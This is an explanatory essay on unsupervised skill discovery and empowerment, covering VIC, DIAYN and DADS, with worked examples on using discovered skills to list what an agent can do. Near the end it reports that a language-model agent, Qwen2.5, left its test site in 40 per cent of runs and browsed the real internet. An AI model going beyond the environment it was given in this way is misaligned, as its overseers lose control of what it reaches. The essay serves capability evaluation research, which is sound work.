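# Unsupervised skill discovery as a way to list what an agent can do

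## What a list of an agent's behaviours would have to be

Unsupervised skill discovery is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Usually a person designs the reward for one task, and the agent learns whatever behaviour collects the most reward. Skill discovery instead rewards the agent for producing many behaviours that an observer could tell apart. A simulated robot trained this way might learn to run forwards, run backwards, hop and do a flip without anyone specifying those behaviours.

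Unsupervised skill discovery is usually meant to give an agent raw material for learning real tasks later. One can also read the resulting set of behaviours as a list of what the agent can do. This use is more demanding, because a set that lacks half the possible movements still helps the agent learn, but may be worse than no list for someone who trusts it to be complete.

### Behaviours nobody planned

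It is fairly clear what an agent has learned when a developer trains it on a single game, but much less clear when a program generates its training tasks by the million.

A real case is XLand, a space of simulated three-dimensional worlds described in DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021). Players move about, handle objects and earn reward for meeting goals such as "be near the purple cube". Software generates the worlds and goals, and trains the agent on those that are neither too easy nor too hard for it at that moment. Each agent in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks. To test the agents, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues wrote 42 tasks by hand (*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, 2021). In one of them, the target stood on an upper floor with no ramp leading up to it, a layout that the training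 generator could not produce. The agent threw objects around until a slab came to rest partly on the upper floor, used a gadget to freeze the slab in place, and walked up it. In a separate test, the agent could carry either of two spheres, one of which a second player also wanted. As training went on, the agent left the contested sphere alone more often, even though this did not necessarily earn it more reward. DeepMind remarks that such behaviours "often appear to be accidental" but occur consistently.

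The agent's ramp trick was discovered because somebody thought to remove the ramps. If the agent had other such tricks, they stayed unknown unless somebody thought of an environment that would reveal them.

A developer may not be able to work out the behaviours from the training set-up. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) discusses open-ended search, meaning algorithms that keep producing new things without a fixed target. The starting conditions of such a search are often so far from its eventual products that prediction may be intractable, although there may be higher-level regularities that further research might exploit.

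Agents are still trained in the style of XLand, which is five years old. In *SIMA 2* (2025), an agent for virtual worlds generated its own practice attempts, a reward model built on Google's Gemini scored them, and the agent trained on the results. Its scores rose on nearly all the training tasks and on most of the held-out tasks in entirely different environments.

People who test language models have the same trouble. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), more than a hundred experts write that new capabilities "sometimes emerge unpredictably" and that tests before deployment do not reliably predict usefulness or risk. Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025), in *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, blame the reliance on fixed, hand-assembled test sets. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, point out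 that test authors cannot probe what they do not think to include, and tried letting a model write the tests. OpenAI's GPT-4o proposed tasks for itself over 5,000 rounds, and 1,330 passed a filter for being interestingly new. About a fifth of the proposals were still passing at the end of the run, so the list was still growing.

Another way round the problem is to do without goals. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) argues that tests built on human-chosen goals miss agents that pursue something outside the measured scope. It proposes measuring empowerment, which is roughly how much an agent's actions determine what happens next, and finds that empowerment correlates strongly with average task performance in text games and in web and tool-use environments. Empowerment can flag influential moments in a run, but it is a number and does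 not describe what the agent can do. A skill discovery method returns the behaviours themselves, which is why it appeals to anyone who wants a list.

### Skills in a small gridworld

Suppose an agent stands near the middle of a room divided into a four-by-four grid of cells. At each step it can move up, down, left or right, or stay put, and occasionally random noise moves it one cell in any of the four directions. In *Variational Intrinsic Control*, Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) tested their skill discovery method, VIC, in a similar noisy room.

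A *state* is a full description of the agent and its surroundings at one moment. In the bare room, the state is the cell the agent occupies. If the room has a movable block, the state also includes the block's cell. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run.

None of these makes a good entry in a list of behaviours. The five actions are the same for a clever agent and a useless one. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (2021) makes this point about video games, where the available keystrokes do not convey what a player can do with them. Trajectories are far too numerous. Ten steps with five actions allow 9,765,625 different action sequences, all of which end in one of sixteen cells. Gregor and colleagues argue for describing behaviour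 by its outcome because many action sequences lead to the same state.

A skill is a level of behaviour between the single action and the full trajectory. The policy receives an extra input, the *skill code* z, which selects its behaviour. In the standard set-up, as in *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025), the training program draws a code at random at the start of each run and holds it constant to the end. A *skill* is the behaviour that results when the policy runs with one fixed code. (Papers also call the code an option, a context or a latent, and some use "option" for the skill itself.) With z = 1 the agent in the room might head for the left wall, and with z = 2 for the right wall. Two runs with z = 1 will rarely match step for step because of the random pushes, so the skill is the behaviour they have in common.

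An agent's *repertoire* is everything it can reliably do in a given environment. An *inventory* is a list of skills meant to describe that repertoire.

### How much the state reveals about the code

Nothing so far forces the two codes to produce different behaviour. The policy could walk to the left wall every time, whatever the value of z. Training therefore needs a measure that is high when the code determines the agent's behaviour and zero when it has no effect. The standard choice comes from information theory.

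*Entropy* measures how uncertain an observer is, on average, about some quantity. For the skill code Z,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) ln p(z),

where the sum runs over the codes and p(z) is the probability of each. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Two equally likely codes have an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.693 nats. If the training program always drew the same code, there would be nothing to wonder about and the entropy would be 0.

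Now let the observer see the state S that the agent reached. Some uncertainty about the code may remain, and its average size is the conditional entropy,

H(Z|S) = −Σ p(s) Σ p(z|s) ln p(z|s),

where the outer sum runs over states and the inner one over codes. *Mutual information* is the drop from the first figure to the second:

I(Z;S) = H(Z) − H(Z|S).

Suppose the observer records only which half of the room the agent is in when the run ends. If z = 1 always ends in the left half and z = 2 always in the right, the half identifies the code, so H(Z|S) is 0 and the mutual information is the full 0.693 nats. If the policy ignores the code, the half gives no information about it, so H(Z|S) stays at 0.693 nats and the mutual information is 0.

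For an intermediate case, suppose each skill ends in its own half nine times out of ten. An observer who sees the agent on the left can be 90 per cent sure that the code was 1, and the same holds on the right for code 2. The remaining uncertainty is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325 nats, so the mutual information is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats. Raising e to the mutual information gives a rough count of the skills the agent controls, which is e^0.693 = 2 for the perfect pair and e^0.368, or about 1.4, for this less reliable pair.

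Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals H(S) − H(S|Z), the overall variety of outcomes minus the unpredictability of the outcome once the code is known. A high value therefore requires both varied outcomes and a fair degree of control over each. Mutual information also cannot exceed the entropy of the codes. For an agent with thirty codes, the number Gregor and colleagues used in their room, it is at most ln 30, or 3.4 nats, however much more the agent might be able to do.

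The tutorial *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) still gives the same difference of entropies as the conceptual objective of skill discovery. The exact probability of each code given each state is unknown in any large environment, so the methods train a network to guess the code and reward the agent when the guess is good.

### The argument for an inventory

The founding papers already treat the output of such training as a list of abilities. Gregor and colleagues ask what options are available to an agent in a given state, and they define the full set as everything that is possible for the agent to achieve, independent of its intentions. Their stated aim is an algorithm that discovers as many of these options as it can. Setting intentions aside is useful for an inventory, because an agent that has never had a reason to build a ramp may still be able to build one. Gregor and colleagues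 then distinguish the theoretical set of all options from the set that matters for an agent's control, which contains the options it knows how to use.

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) introduced DIAYN, the best-known method in the field, in *Diversity Is All You Need*. They are more guarded. Among several practical uses for skills, they mention that in an unfamiliar environment it is hard to determine "what tasks an agent should be able to learn", and they write that skill discovery "partially answers this question". This is a passing remark in the introduction, and most of the applications they test concern learning later tasks faster, so we should not infer much from it. The remark is also about what an agent could *learn*, which is different from what it can already do. For example, the XLand agent never scored on a test task that required it to lead a follower onto a particular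 floor, but it succeeded consistently after 30 minutes of further training on that task.

Neither paper spells out how one gets from a set of skills to an inventory that somebody could rely on. The argument seems to need four premises:

1. Each discovered skill is something the agent can reliably do.
2. Skills with different codes are different behaviours.
3. The search leaves nothing important out.
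4. The skills found belong to the agent under examination.

Suppose a developer wants to put the XLand agent in a building where the upper floor is off limits, and has only a list of the agent's skills to go by.

The skills on the list have to be reliable. Otherwise, an entry for climbing to the upper floor on an improvised ramp may record only a lucky throw. The developer would then take precautions against an ability the agent barely has or, if the job requires that ability, wrongly rely on it. Even a true entry must state the conditions under which it holds. The XLand agent, for example, built a single ramp successfully but failed the tests that called for several.

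Different codes must mean different behaviours, or the list will contain near-duplicates. A hundred entries might include ninety slightly different ways of standing near a wall. The developer would mistake a long list for a wide range of behaviours, and would learn nothing by counting entries to compare two agents. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that a slight difference in states makes two skills distinguishable without making them different in any way a person would care about.

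In this building, the most harmful flaw in the list is a gap. The developer finds no entry for reaching the upper floor without a ramp, has the ramps removed, and assumes the agent can no longer get there. An incomplete list is still useful, because a sound entry shows that a behaviour is possible. But it cannot rule any behaviour out, which is what the developer wanted it for. The word "important" in the premise also depends on a judgement. A method that receives no task has no measure of importance, so the developer has to supply one, perhaps after the search.

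The last premise is easy to overlook because "agent" can mean either a body in an environment, with its sensors and possible actions, or one particular trained policy. VIC and DIAYN learn their own policy as they search. Suppose the developer runs such a method in XLand and gets an accurate, varied and thorough list. If the list describes only the newly trained policy, it may include skills that the agent meant for the building has never learned, and it may omit the trick with the slab, which that agent learned somewhere in 3.4 million tasks.

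## Counting the outcomes an agent can bring about

The idea of empowerment is older than skill discovery. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted to measure how much control an animal or robot has over its surroundings, without reference to any task. Counting its available actions does not work, because several actions can have the same result and one action can have several results. They therefore treated the agent and its world as a communication channel. A sequence of actions A goes in at one end, and some steps later a sensor reading S comes out at the other. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the most information that the reading could carry about the actions:

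E = max I(A;S), where the maximum runs over all ways of choosing among the action sequences.

This formula doesn't include a trained policy, so empowerment in the original sense is a property of an agent's body and its environment. It measures "what the agent can potentially do, not what it actually does".

The number of outcomes depends on what the sensor records. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. The two actions count as one outcome if the sensor records only which page is showing, and as two if it also records which hand turned it. Similarly, climbing to an upper floor by a ramp and climbing there by a slab count as one outcome if the examiner records only the agent's position, and as two if the examiner also records the slab's position.

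### From nats to a number of outcomes

Empowerment is easiest to interpret when nothing is random. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in their introduction to the topic that it then equals the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. Each action sequence leads to exactly one state, so H(S|A) is zero and the mutual information is H(S), which is largest when all the reachable states are equally likely.

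Without the random pushes, an agent that starts on one of the four central cells of the four-by-four room has 25 possible two-step action sequences, but these end in only 11 different cells. Its empowerment is ln 11, or 2.40 nats, and raising e to that power gives back the 11. From a corner, the same 25 sequences reach 6 cells, so empowerment there is 1.79 nats.

With noise, the exponential is usually not a whole number. For example, it was 1.4 for the unreliable pair of skills. This means that, over many runs, an observer could learn as much about the agent's choices as from 1.4 perfectly reliable outcomes.

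In VIC, Gregor and colleagues replaced action sequences with options, and they gave a small example of why the formula needs a maximum. Suppose an agent has three options. Option 1 always leads to state 1, while options 2 and 3 both always lead to state 2. There are three codes but only two things the agent can bring about. If it picks each option a third of the time, it ends in state 1 with probability 1/3 and in state 2 with probability 2/3. The mutual information is

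−(1/3) ln(1/3) − (2/3) ln(2/3) = 0.637 nats,

which corresponds to 1.89 outcomes. If it picks option 1 half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each, both states have probability 1/2. The mutual information rises to ln 2, or 0.693 nats, and the count is exactly 2. How the agent divides its choices between the two duplicates makes no difference, as long as they add up to a half.

The standard Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the best probabilities. It starts with equal probabilities, multiplies each option's probability by exp(D), and rescales the results to sum to 1. D measures how much that option's outcomes differ from the average over all options. In the example, D is ln 3 for option 1 and ln 1.5 for the others. Multiplying gives 1, 1/2 and 1/2, which rescale to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so one round is enough here.

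Exact duplicates were one of the worries about an inventory. Taking the maximum keeps them from raising the number, but the set of options still has three entries, and someone has to notice that two of them are the same.

The exact calculation soon becomes impossible, so larger worlds require an estimate. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) points out that each additional step multiplies the number of action sequences by the number of actions. With five actions and 25 steps, there are about 300 quadrillion sequences.

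### A lower bound that training can raise

VIC's estimate starts from the form of mutual information that uses the code. Writing z for the option and s for the state in which the run ends,

I(Z;S) = H(Z) + Σ p(z,s) ln p(z|s).

Since p(z|s) is unknown, Gregor and colleagues replace it with q(z|s), the guess of a trained network, the *discriminator*:

J = H(Z) + Σ p(z,s) ln q(z|s).

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

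I(Z;S) − J = Σ p(s) Σ p(z|s) ln [p(z|s)/q(z|s)].

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the guessed ones. It is never negative and is zero only when the two agree, so J is a lower bound on the mutual information. A better discriminator brings J closer to the true value.

The two skills that each end in their own half of the room nine times out of ten have a true mutual information of 0.368 nats. A discriminator that always assigns each skill a probability of 50 per cent gives a lower bound of 0. One that assigns 90 per cent to the likelier skill gives the full 0.368. An overconfident one that assigns it 99 per cent gives only 0.224, because its rare errors lower the bound sharply.

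The first of VIC's two algorithms has a fixed set of options. Božić, Tadić and Nikolić (2022), in *Intrinsically motivated option learning*, set out its loop as follows:

1. Draw an option z using the current choice probabilities p(z).
2. Run the policy with z until it stops, and record the final state s.
3. Train the discriminator to give z a higher probability at s.
4. Compute the reward ln q(z|s) − ln p(z).
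5. Use any reinforcement learning algorithm to make the policy collect more of this reward.
6. Make z a more likely choice if the reward was high, and start again from s.

This is an *intrinsic reward*, which the learning method computes itself, without a task. Its average is J, so averaging it during training gives a running estimate of empowerment. Step 6 can let the choice probabilities collapse onto a few options. One can also skip that step and keep the probabilities fixed.

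Gregor and colleagues gave thirty options equal probability in their noisy room. The reward is then ln 30 when the final state identifies the option with certainty, and zero when it gives no information about the option. After training, different options took the agent to different, compact regions of the room. This worked with a simple linear learner, but it failed with neural networks until they alternated between training the policy with the reward frozen and training the reward with the policy frozen. They attribute the failure to a reward that is noisy, keeps changing, and discourages the agent from entering new states.

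Their second algorithm has no separate codes, and treats the run itself as the option. It uses two networks. The acting policy chooses each action from what has happened so far. The other network receives the same history plus the final observation of the run, and learns to predict which action came next. The reward for a run is

Σ [ln q(action | history, ending) − ln p(action | history)],

summed over its steps, where p is the acting policy's probability and q the predictor's.

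Suppose the acting policy goes left or right with equal probability and the run ends on that side. The predictor can then assign probability 1 to the action taken, given the ending, so the reward is ln 1 − ln 0.5 = 0.693. Now suppose the policy chooses with equal probability between "up, then right" and "right, then up". Both end in the same cell, so the predictor can do no better than assign each a probability of 0.5, and the reward is 0. The agent is rewarded only for choices that can be inferred from how the run ends.

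Training alternates between two kinds of update. In the full update, the acting policy makes a run, the predictor trains on that run, and the acting policy then trains on the reward. In the exploratory update, the actions are partly random and only the predictor trains. Even a random run shows one way to reach the state where it ends, so the predictor always has sound examples. The method also has no preset number of options that would cap the result.

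### Four counts, and what the blocks added

Gregor and colleagues report these results for the second algorithm:

| World | Actions per run | Empowerment (nats) | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms, 25 × 25 cells, no noise | 25 | 6.0 | about 403 |
| 3D world, seen through 40 × 40 pixel images | 12 | 5.4 | 221 |
| 6 × 6 grid with three pushable blocks | 15 | 7.1 | about 1,200 |
| Pairs of handwritten digits | 10 | 4.6 | 99.5 |

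Each count is e raised to an average in nats, so it is a typical figure rather than a tally of places checked. In the four rooms, an agent acting at random rarely finds the narrow doors within 25 steps. The trained agent went straight through them, and its runs ended spread almost evenly over the cells it could reach.

The digit world is the best test of accuracy because the right answer is known. The agent sees two handwritten digits and can raise or lower either one, with 9 wrapping around to 0. Whenever a digit changes, the program draws a random handwritten example of the new one. There are 3.6 billion possible pairs of images, but the agent controls only which of 100 pairs of digits it sees, and ten actions are just enough to get from any pair to any other. The method's estimate was 99.5, almost exactly 100, so it did not count differences in handwriting, which the agent can't control.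 It also did not count the movements of two dots that wandered at random around the four rooms.

The blocks are more interesting for finding abilities that nobody planned. The agent moves around a grid of 36 cells and can push the blocks, but only one at a time. In a typical run after training, it pushed one block down, went round the second and pushed it up, and then pushed the third down. Gregor and colleagues plotted the estimate during training. The agent first learned only to go to different cells. It later learned to move the blocks too, and the estimate rose to 7.1 nats.

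Even an examiner who knew nothing about blocks could have told from that curve that, once the estimate passed 3.6 nats, the agent must be controlling something other than its own position, because position alone can account for at most 36 outcomes. To find out what, the examiner would have to watch some runs. The inference also depends on knowing the limit of 36. If nobody knows how many outcomes movement alone allows, a rise may just as well mean that the agent has become better at walking.

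Song and colleagues found similar jumps with language-model agents. In a text version of a gridworld, an agent shut in by boxes had more empowerment when it could move them. They also altered a shopping site's administration pages so that the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could log in. GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. The estimator, which had no information that logging in mattered, assigned an average empowerment of 0.268 bits to typing valid credentials and −0.094 bits to typing invalid ones. (True mutual information cannot be negative, so the negative value is an approximation error.)

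### Fixed action sequences miss most of the control

In Klyubin and colleagues' definition, the agent chooses all its actions in advance, which makes the plan *open-loop*. With a *closed-loop* option, such as one of VIC's policies, the agent chooses each action based on the current state. The difference hardly matters in a world without noise. With noise, an agent that follows a fixed sequence drifts further off course at every step, while one that observes its state can correct itself.

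Gregor and colleagues measured the gap between closed-loop options and open-loop sequences by adding random pushes to their grids. In the largest, a 25 by 25 four-room grid with runs of 25 steps, the closed-loop count was 45.9 and the open-loop count was 4.7. In a 10 by 10 open grid, doubling the run from 10 to 20 steps raised the closed-loop count from 12.6 to 15.1, but the open-loop count only from 3.7 to 4.1.

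"Variational Intrinsic Control" (VIC) also describes a world in which the open-loop measure gets worse as plans get longer. A safe corridor opens onto a square laid out like a chessboard. On one colour only moves left and right are safe, and on the other only moves up and down. Any other action sends the agent to a trap that it rarely escapes. Moves sometimes fail, so an agent that acts without observing its position quickly loses track of which colour it is on. The exact calculation for fixed sequences gave very low empowerment in the square, and longer sequences lowered it further. With VIC's closed-loop options, the agent moved around the square safely.

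*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) defines the closed-loop version more rigorously, using *directed information*, which adds up, step by step, how much the actions so far reveal about the next state. This measure can never be smaller than the open-loop one, because fixed sequences are among the policies it maximises over. The difference matters because an examiner who relied on fixed sequences would judge an agent nearly helpless in exactly the situations where its skill lies in reacting.

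### When chance gets counted as control

VIC's second algorithm has a problem of its own in noisy worlds, which Kwon (2020), in *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited*, identified. The option in that algorithm is the whole trajectory, including the states along the way. The information it shares with the ending therefore has two parts at each step:

ln [p(action | history, ending) / p(action | history)] + ln [p(next state | history, action, ending) / p(next state | history, action)].

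VIC's reward contains only the first term. In a deterministic world the second term is ln(1/1), which is zero, so omitting it has no effect. But if an agent can enter a certain room only by slipping, and it slips 30 per cent of the time, then knowing that the run ended in that room raises the probability of the slip from 0.3 to 1. The missing term is then ln(1/0.3), or about 1.2 nats. These omissions add up over a run and lead training to a worse solution.

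Kwon estimates the missing term and adds it back. One version learns the probabilities of the next state directly, with and without knowledge of the ending, which requires knowing the number of possible states. The other adds a little Gaussian noise to each state and fits a mixture of Gaussians. The original method and both corrected versions reached the maximum in small deterministic worlds, but only the corrected versions did in noisy ones. In a noisy grid with 35 small rooms, the original never reached the far rooms, while the second corrected version reached them all. Kwon also ran this version on a simulated two-legged "cheetah", where it learned triple backflips and kept producing new behaviours as training continued.

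The corrected measure, however, can count outcomes that the agent does not control. A full trajectory determines its own ending, so H(S|Z) is zero and the measure reduces to H(S), the entropy of the endings, whatever caused their variety. Suppose an agent has only one possible action, and a fair coin toss then moves it left or right. The agent controls nothing, but its endings have an entropy of 0.693 nats, which the corrected measure counts as two outcomes. VIC's original reward is zero in this case, because the ending gives no information about an action that was already certain. Kwon's version is better at getting an agent to varied places, but it is less reliable as a count of what the agent itself brings about.

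### What an examiner can read from the count

The count is most useful when one can also calculate the maximum. If a set of options reaches 99.5 of 100 possible outcomes, it misses very few outcomes of the kind recorded. Song and colleagues made this comparison for language-model agents in small puzzles. As they added boxes to a grid, or disks to the Tower of Hanoi, the agents fell further below the maximum.

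In larger worlds the maximum is unknown, and the estimate is only a lower bound on it. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, distinguish *effective* empowerment, the mutual information that one particular set of skills achieves, from *potential* empowerment, the capacity itself, which is the most that any set of skills could achieve. Skill discovery methods train and measure the effective kind, so a low result may mean that the body can do little or that the training went badly. Effective empowerment can be far below potential empowerment. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step from their agents' prompts, effective empowerment in a gridworld fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits, although the world and the available moves were the same. A developer can't use the estimate to rule out a dangerous ability, because that requires an upper bound.

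Outcomes are also hard to count for robots, because positions and joint angles vary continuously and a perfectly precise agent could reach infinitely many of them. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) therefore treats empowerment as the volume of reachable final states. Turning that volume into a count requires deciding how far apart two outcomes must be to count as different. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) does this by adding noise to the agent's sensor, which keeps the capacity finite. *C-STEP* (2026) gives a formula for a deterministic agent and one continuous variable: the capacity is the largest achievable entropy of the outcome minus ln(ε√(2πe)), where ε is the size of the assumed noise. Halving ε adds ln 2 to the capacity and so doubles the count, even though the agent hasn't changed. A claim that a robot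 can do 500 things therefore needs to state the resolution. Comparisons between two starting states are still valid, since the noise term is the same for both. Ji and colleagues prove that in a continuous world, any number of skills can count as distinct even if all of them keep the agent within an arbitrarily small region.

The count also gives every outcome the same weight. Suppose an agent in a building can set ten light switches, which makes 1,024 outcomes. If it then learns to unlock the door to the forbidden upper floor, and the record includes whether the door is locked, the count doubles to 2,048. An eleventh light switch would have had the same effect. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that empowerment can grow without limit through control over things that are irrelevant to all the goals under consideration. Song and colleagues found that the model Qwen2.5 did badly in tasks on a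 copy of Reddit but scored high on empowerment, because in 40 per cent of its runs it left the test site and browsed the real internet. The score was useful in reflecting behaviour outside the planned test, but they had to read the runs to identify that behaviour.

Finally, VIC records only how a run ends. An agent that climbs to the upper floor and comes back down ends in the same state as one that never left the ground floor, so the visit adds nothing to the count. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues apply their measure to the whole sequence of states. This would register the visit, but it would also count every route across the ground floor as a separate outcome.

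## Skills told apart by their states or by their predictable effects

VIC scores a run only by its final state. Eysenbach and colleagues addressed this with DIAYN, in which the discriminator predicts the code at every step. An agent that climbs to the upper floor and comes back down then earns reward for its time up there, as long as its other skills stay on the lower floor. DADS, a later method from Google, instead uses a network to predict the next state from the code and the current state.

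Both methods try to raise the mutual information between codes and states, but they start from different formulas for it. Campos, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *Explore, Discover and Learn*, call H(Z) − H(Z|S) the *reverse* form and H(S) − H(S|Z) the *forward* form. They class VIC and DIAYN as reverse methods and DADS as a forward one. The two forms are equal, but in a large environment a network has to estimate the probabilities, and the skills an agent learns depend on which probabilities the network estimates.

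### Guessing the code at every step

Eysenbach and colleagues wanted skills to differ in the states the agent visits, and not merely in its actions. An observer cannot tell how hard a robot arm squeezes a cup if the cup doesn't move, so a harder squeeze should not count as a new skill. They also wanted each skill to act as randomly as it can while remaining recognisable. Writing A for the action, they maximise

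F = I(S;Z) + H(A|S) − I(A;Z|S).

I(S;Z) is the familiar mutual information between states and codes. H(A|S) is high when the skills, taken together, use many different actions in each state. I(A;Z|S) is what an observer who already knows the state would learn about the code from the action, and subtracting it removes the incentive to differ in actions alone. Writing both mutual informations as differences of entropies gives

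F = H(Z) − H(Z|S) + H(A|S) − [H(A|S) − H(A|S,Z)]
= H(Z) − H(Z|S) + H(A|S,Z).

The last term is the randomness of each skill's own actions. Soft actor-critic, the reinforcement learning algorithm that trains the policy, already rewards randomness, and Eysenbach and colleagues give it a weight of 0.1. The other two terms are the mutual information. As in VIC, the discriminator's guess q(z|s) replaces the unknown p(z|s), which gives a lower bound. The intrinsic reward also has the same formula as VIC's, except that the agent now receives it at every step:

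r = ln q(z|s) − ln p(z).

With 20 equally likely codes, p(z) is 1/20. If the discriminator identifies the correct code with certainty, the reward is ln 20, or 3.0 nats. If it gives the correct code a probability of 50 per cent, the reward is ln 10, or 2.3 nats, so the agent can still get about three quarters of the maximum. The reward is 0 at 5 per cent, which is chance, and −1.6 nats at 1 per cent.

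When codes are equally likely, the term −ln p(z) adds the same 3.0 nats to the reward at every step. This constant has no bearing on how distinguishable the skills are, but it can affect which skills end up on the list. Without it, every reward would be zero or negative, so an agent able to end its own run, as a simulated hopping robot does by falling over, would do best to end it at once. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore keep the term, and suggest removing it in environments where a quick finish is desirable.

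The randomness term is meant to push skills apart. A skill that acts randomly tends to drift, so if it operates close to another skill, it will enter states where the discriminator confuses the two. Eysenbach and colleagues tried different weights for this term in a task where a point moves around a two-dimensional box. With a low weight, the skills travelled far in different directions but left large areas unvisited. A higher weight spread them over more of the box, and a still higher one made them hard to tell apart.

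If the randomness term is ignored, Eysenbach and colleagues prove that two skills in a plain grid are optimal when they divide the cells evenly and each visits the cells in its own half equally often. In the four-by-four room without noise, code 1 might cover the upper eight cells and code 2 the lower eight. Every cell then identifies the code, and the mutual information reaches its maximum of 0.693 nats. With the randomness term at full weight, this pair is within 0.17 nats of the best possible score. The loss comes from the border, where a skill has to avoid moves that would take it into the other half. Divisions with short borders, such as a doorway between two rooms, therefore score higher under DIAYN.

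Skills may also share some states. In another test, the agent started in a narrow hallway that opened into a large room. Every skill took the agent down the hallway, even though it earned little reward there, because different skills could then take it to different parts of the room.

### Keeping every code in use

VIC can adjust how often it draws each code, while DIAYN keeps all codes equally likely. Eysenbach and colleagues found that learning these probabilities leads to a "Matthew effect", in which the agent mostly practices the skills that are already distinctive.

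At any point in training, the skill probabilities that maximise the objective are proportional to exp(ℓ(z)), where ℓ(z) is the average of ln q(z|s) over the states that skill z visits. Suppose that early in training the discriminator recognises five of 50 skills with certainty and does no better than chance on the other 45. The five have ℓ = 0 and a weight of 1, while the others have ℓ = ln(1/50) and a weight of 0.02. Scaling the weights to sum to 1 gives the five skills 85 per cent of all runs. The other 45 rarely run, so they have few opportunities to improve.

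Eysenbach and colleagues track this with the *effective number of skills*, exp(H[Z]). Fifty equally likely codes have an entropy of 3.9 nats and an effective number of 50. In the example just given, the number drops to about 11. They trained agents with fixed and with learned probabilities on three tasks: controlling a running robot, balancing a pole and driving an underpowered car up a hill. Learning the probabilities reduced the effective number by a factor of about ten.

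This number measures how evenly the training program draws the codes. With fixed probabilities it is 50 by construction, even if all 50 codes produce the same behaviour. The number of behaviours an observer could tell apart is closer to exp(I(Z;S)), which can be far smaller. The experiment is good evidence that learned probabilities leave most codes with too little practice, but it doesn't establish that DIAYN finds 50 different skills. The comparison was with a version of DIAYN that learned its probabilities, and Gregor and colleagues had also kept VIC's thirty options equally likely in their noisy room.

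A finite set of equally likely codes can understate what the agent controls. With VIC's three options, two of which were duplicates, choosing among them with equal probability gave 0.637 nats when 0.693 was achievable.

### What DIAYN's robots learned

Eysenbach and colleagues ran DIAYN on three standard simulated bodies. The half-cheetah, a flat two-legged runner, learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, run in place, do backflips and fall onto its nose. The one-legged hopper learned to balance, hop in both directions and dive. The four-legged ant learned to jump, rotate in place, flip onto its back and walk along many kinds of curved path.

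Eysenbach and colleagues then scored the skills on the usual benchmark tasks, which were not used in training. Some hopper skills hopped or stood for a whole run and scored at least 1,000, while algorithms trained directly on that task typically score 1,000 to 3,000. Others fell over immediately and scored under 100. None of the ant's skills walked in a straight line, although its body can do so and a person would probably check for that first. They explain that the ant's skills moved in different patterns so that they could be told apart.

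One can also use the discriminator to search the list for a skill that matches someone else's run, by picking the code z that maximises the product of q(z|s) over the states in that run. For the half-cheetah, this found skills that matched demonstrations of standing upright, flipping and falling on its face, but none that matched a handstand. Across 600 tests on simpler systems, the discriminator's score predicted well how closely the chosen skill followed the demonstration. A developer with a recording of a worrying behaviour could use this method to check whether the list contains anything like it, but an agent may be able to do things that aren't on the list, as the handstand shows.

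### Predicting the effect of a code

Sharma, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills*, started from a different problem, which is that a model predicting everything a four-legged robot might do is very hard to learn. A model of one gait is much easier to learn, so their method, DADS, looks for skills with predictable effects while learning to predict those effects. Sharma (2020), in *DADS*, a plain-language account of the method, calls predictable change a fundamental attribute of skills.

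Writing S′ for the next state, DADS maximises

I(S′;Z|S) = H(S′|S) − H(S′|S,Z).

This is the forward form applied to a single step, with the current state already known. It equals the average of ln [p(s′|s,z) / p(s′|s)]. A network called the *skill-dynamics* model learns an estimate q(s′|s,z) of the numerator. The denominator is the probability of the same step when the code is unknown, and DADS estimates it by averaging the model's predictions over L codes drawn at random:

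r = ln [q(s′|s,z) / ((1/L) Σ q(s′|s,zᵢ))].

Training alternates between improving the model's predictions on recent runs and training the policy on this reward.

Suppose one skill is meant to step left and another to step right, and each goes the wrong way one time in ten. When the "right" skill steps right, the model assigns that step a probability of 0.9 under the "right" code and 0.1 under the "left" code, which average 0.5. The reward is ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.588. When the skill steps the wrong way, the reward is ln(0.1/0.5), or −1.609. The expected reward is therefore 0.368 nats, the same as under the reverse form for two skills that were each recognisable nine times in ten.

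The forward reward gives a less reliable total, however. In DIAYN, network errors can only lower the estimate. In DADS, errors in the numerator lower it but errors in the denominator raise it, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, so a developer can't treat the average reward as a minimum count of the agent's skills. The average in the denominator also assumes that every code is equally likely in every state. Sharma and colleagues consider this reasonable for walking, because a gait should be usable anywhere. It seems less reasonable in a building where only one skill ever enters a certain room.

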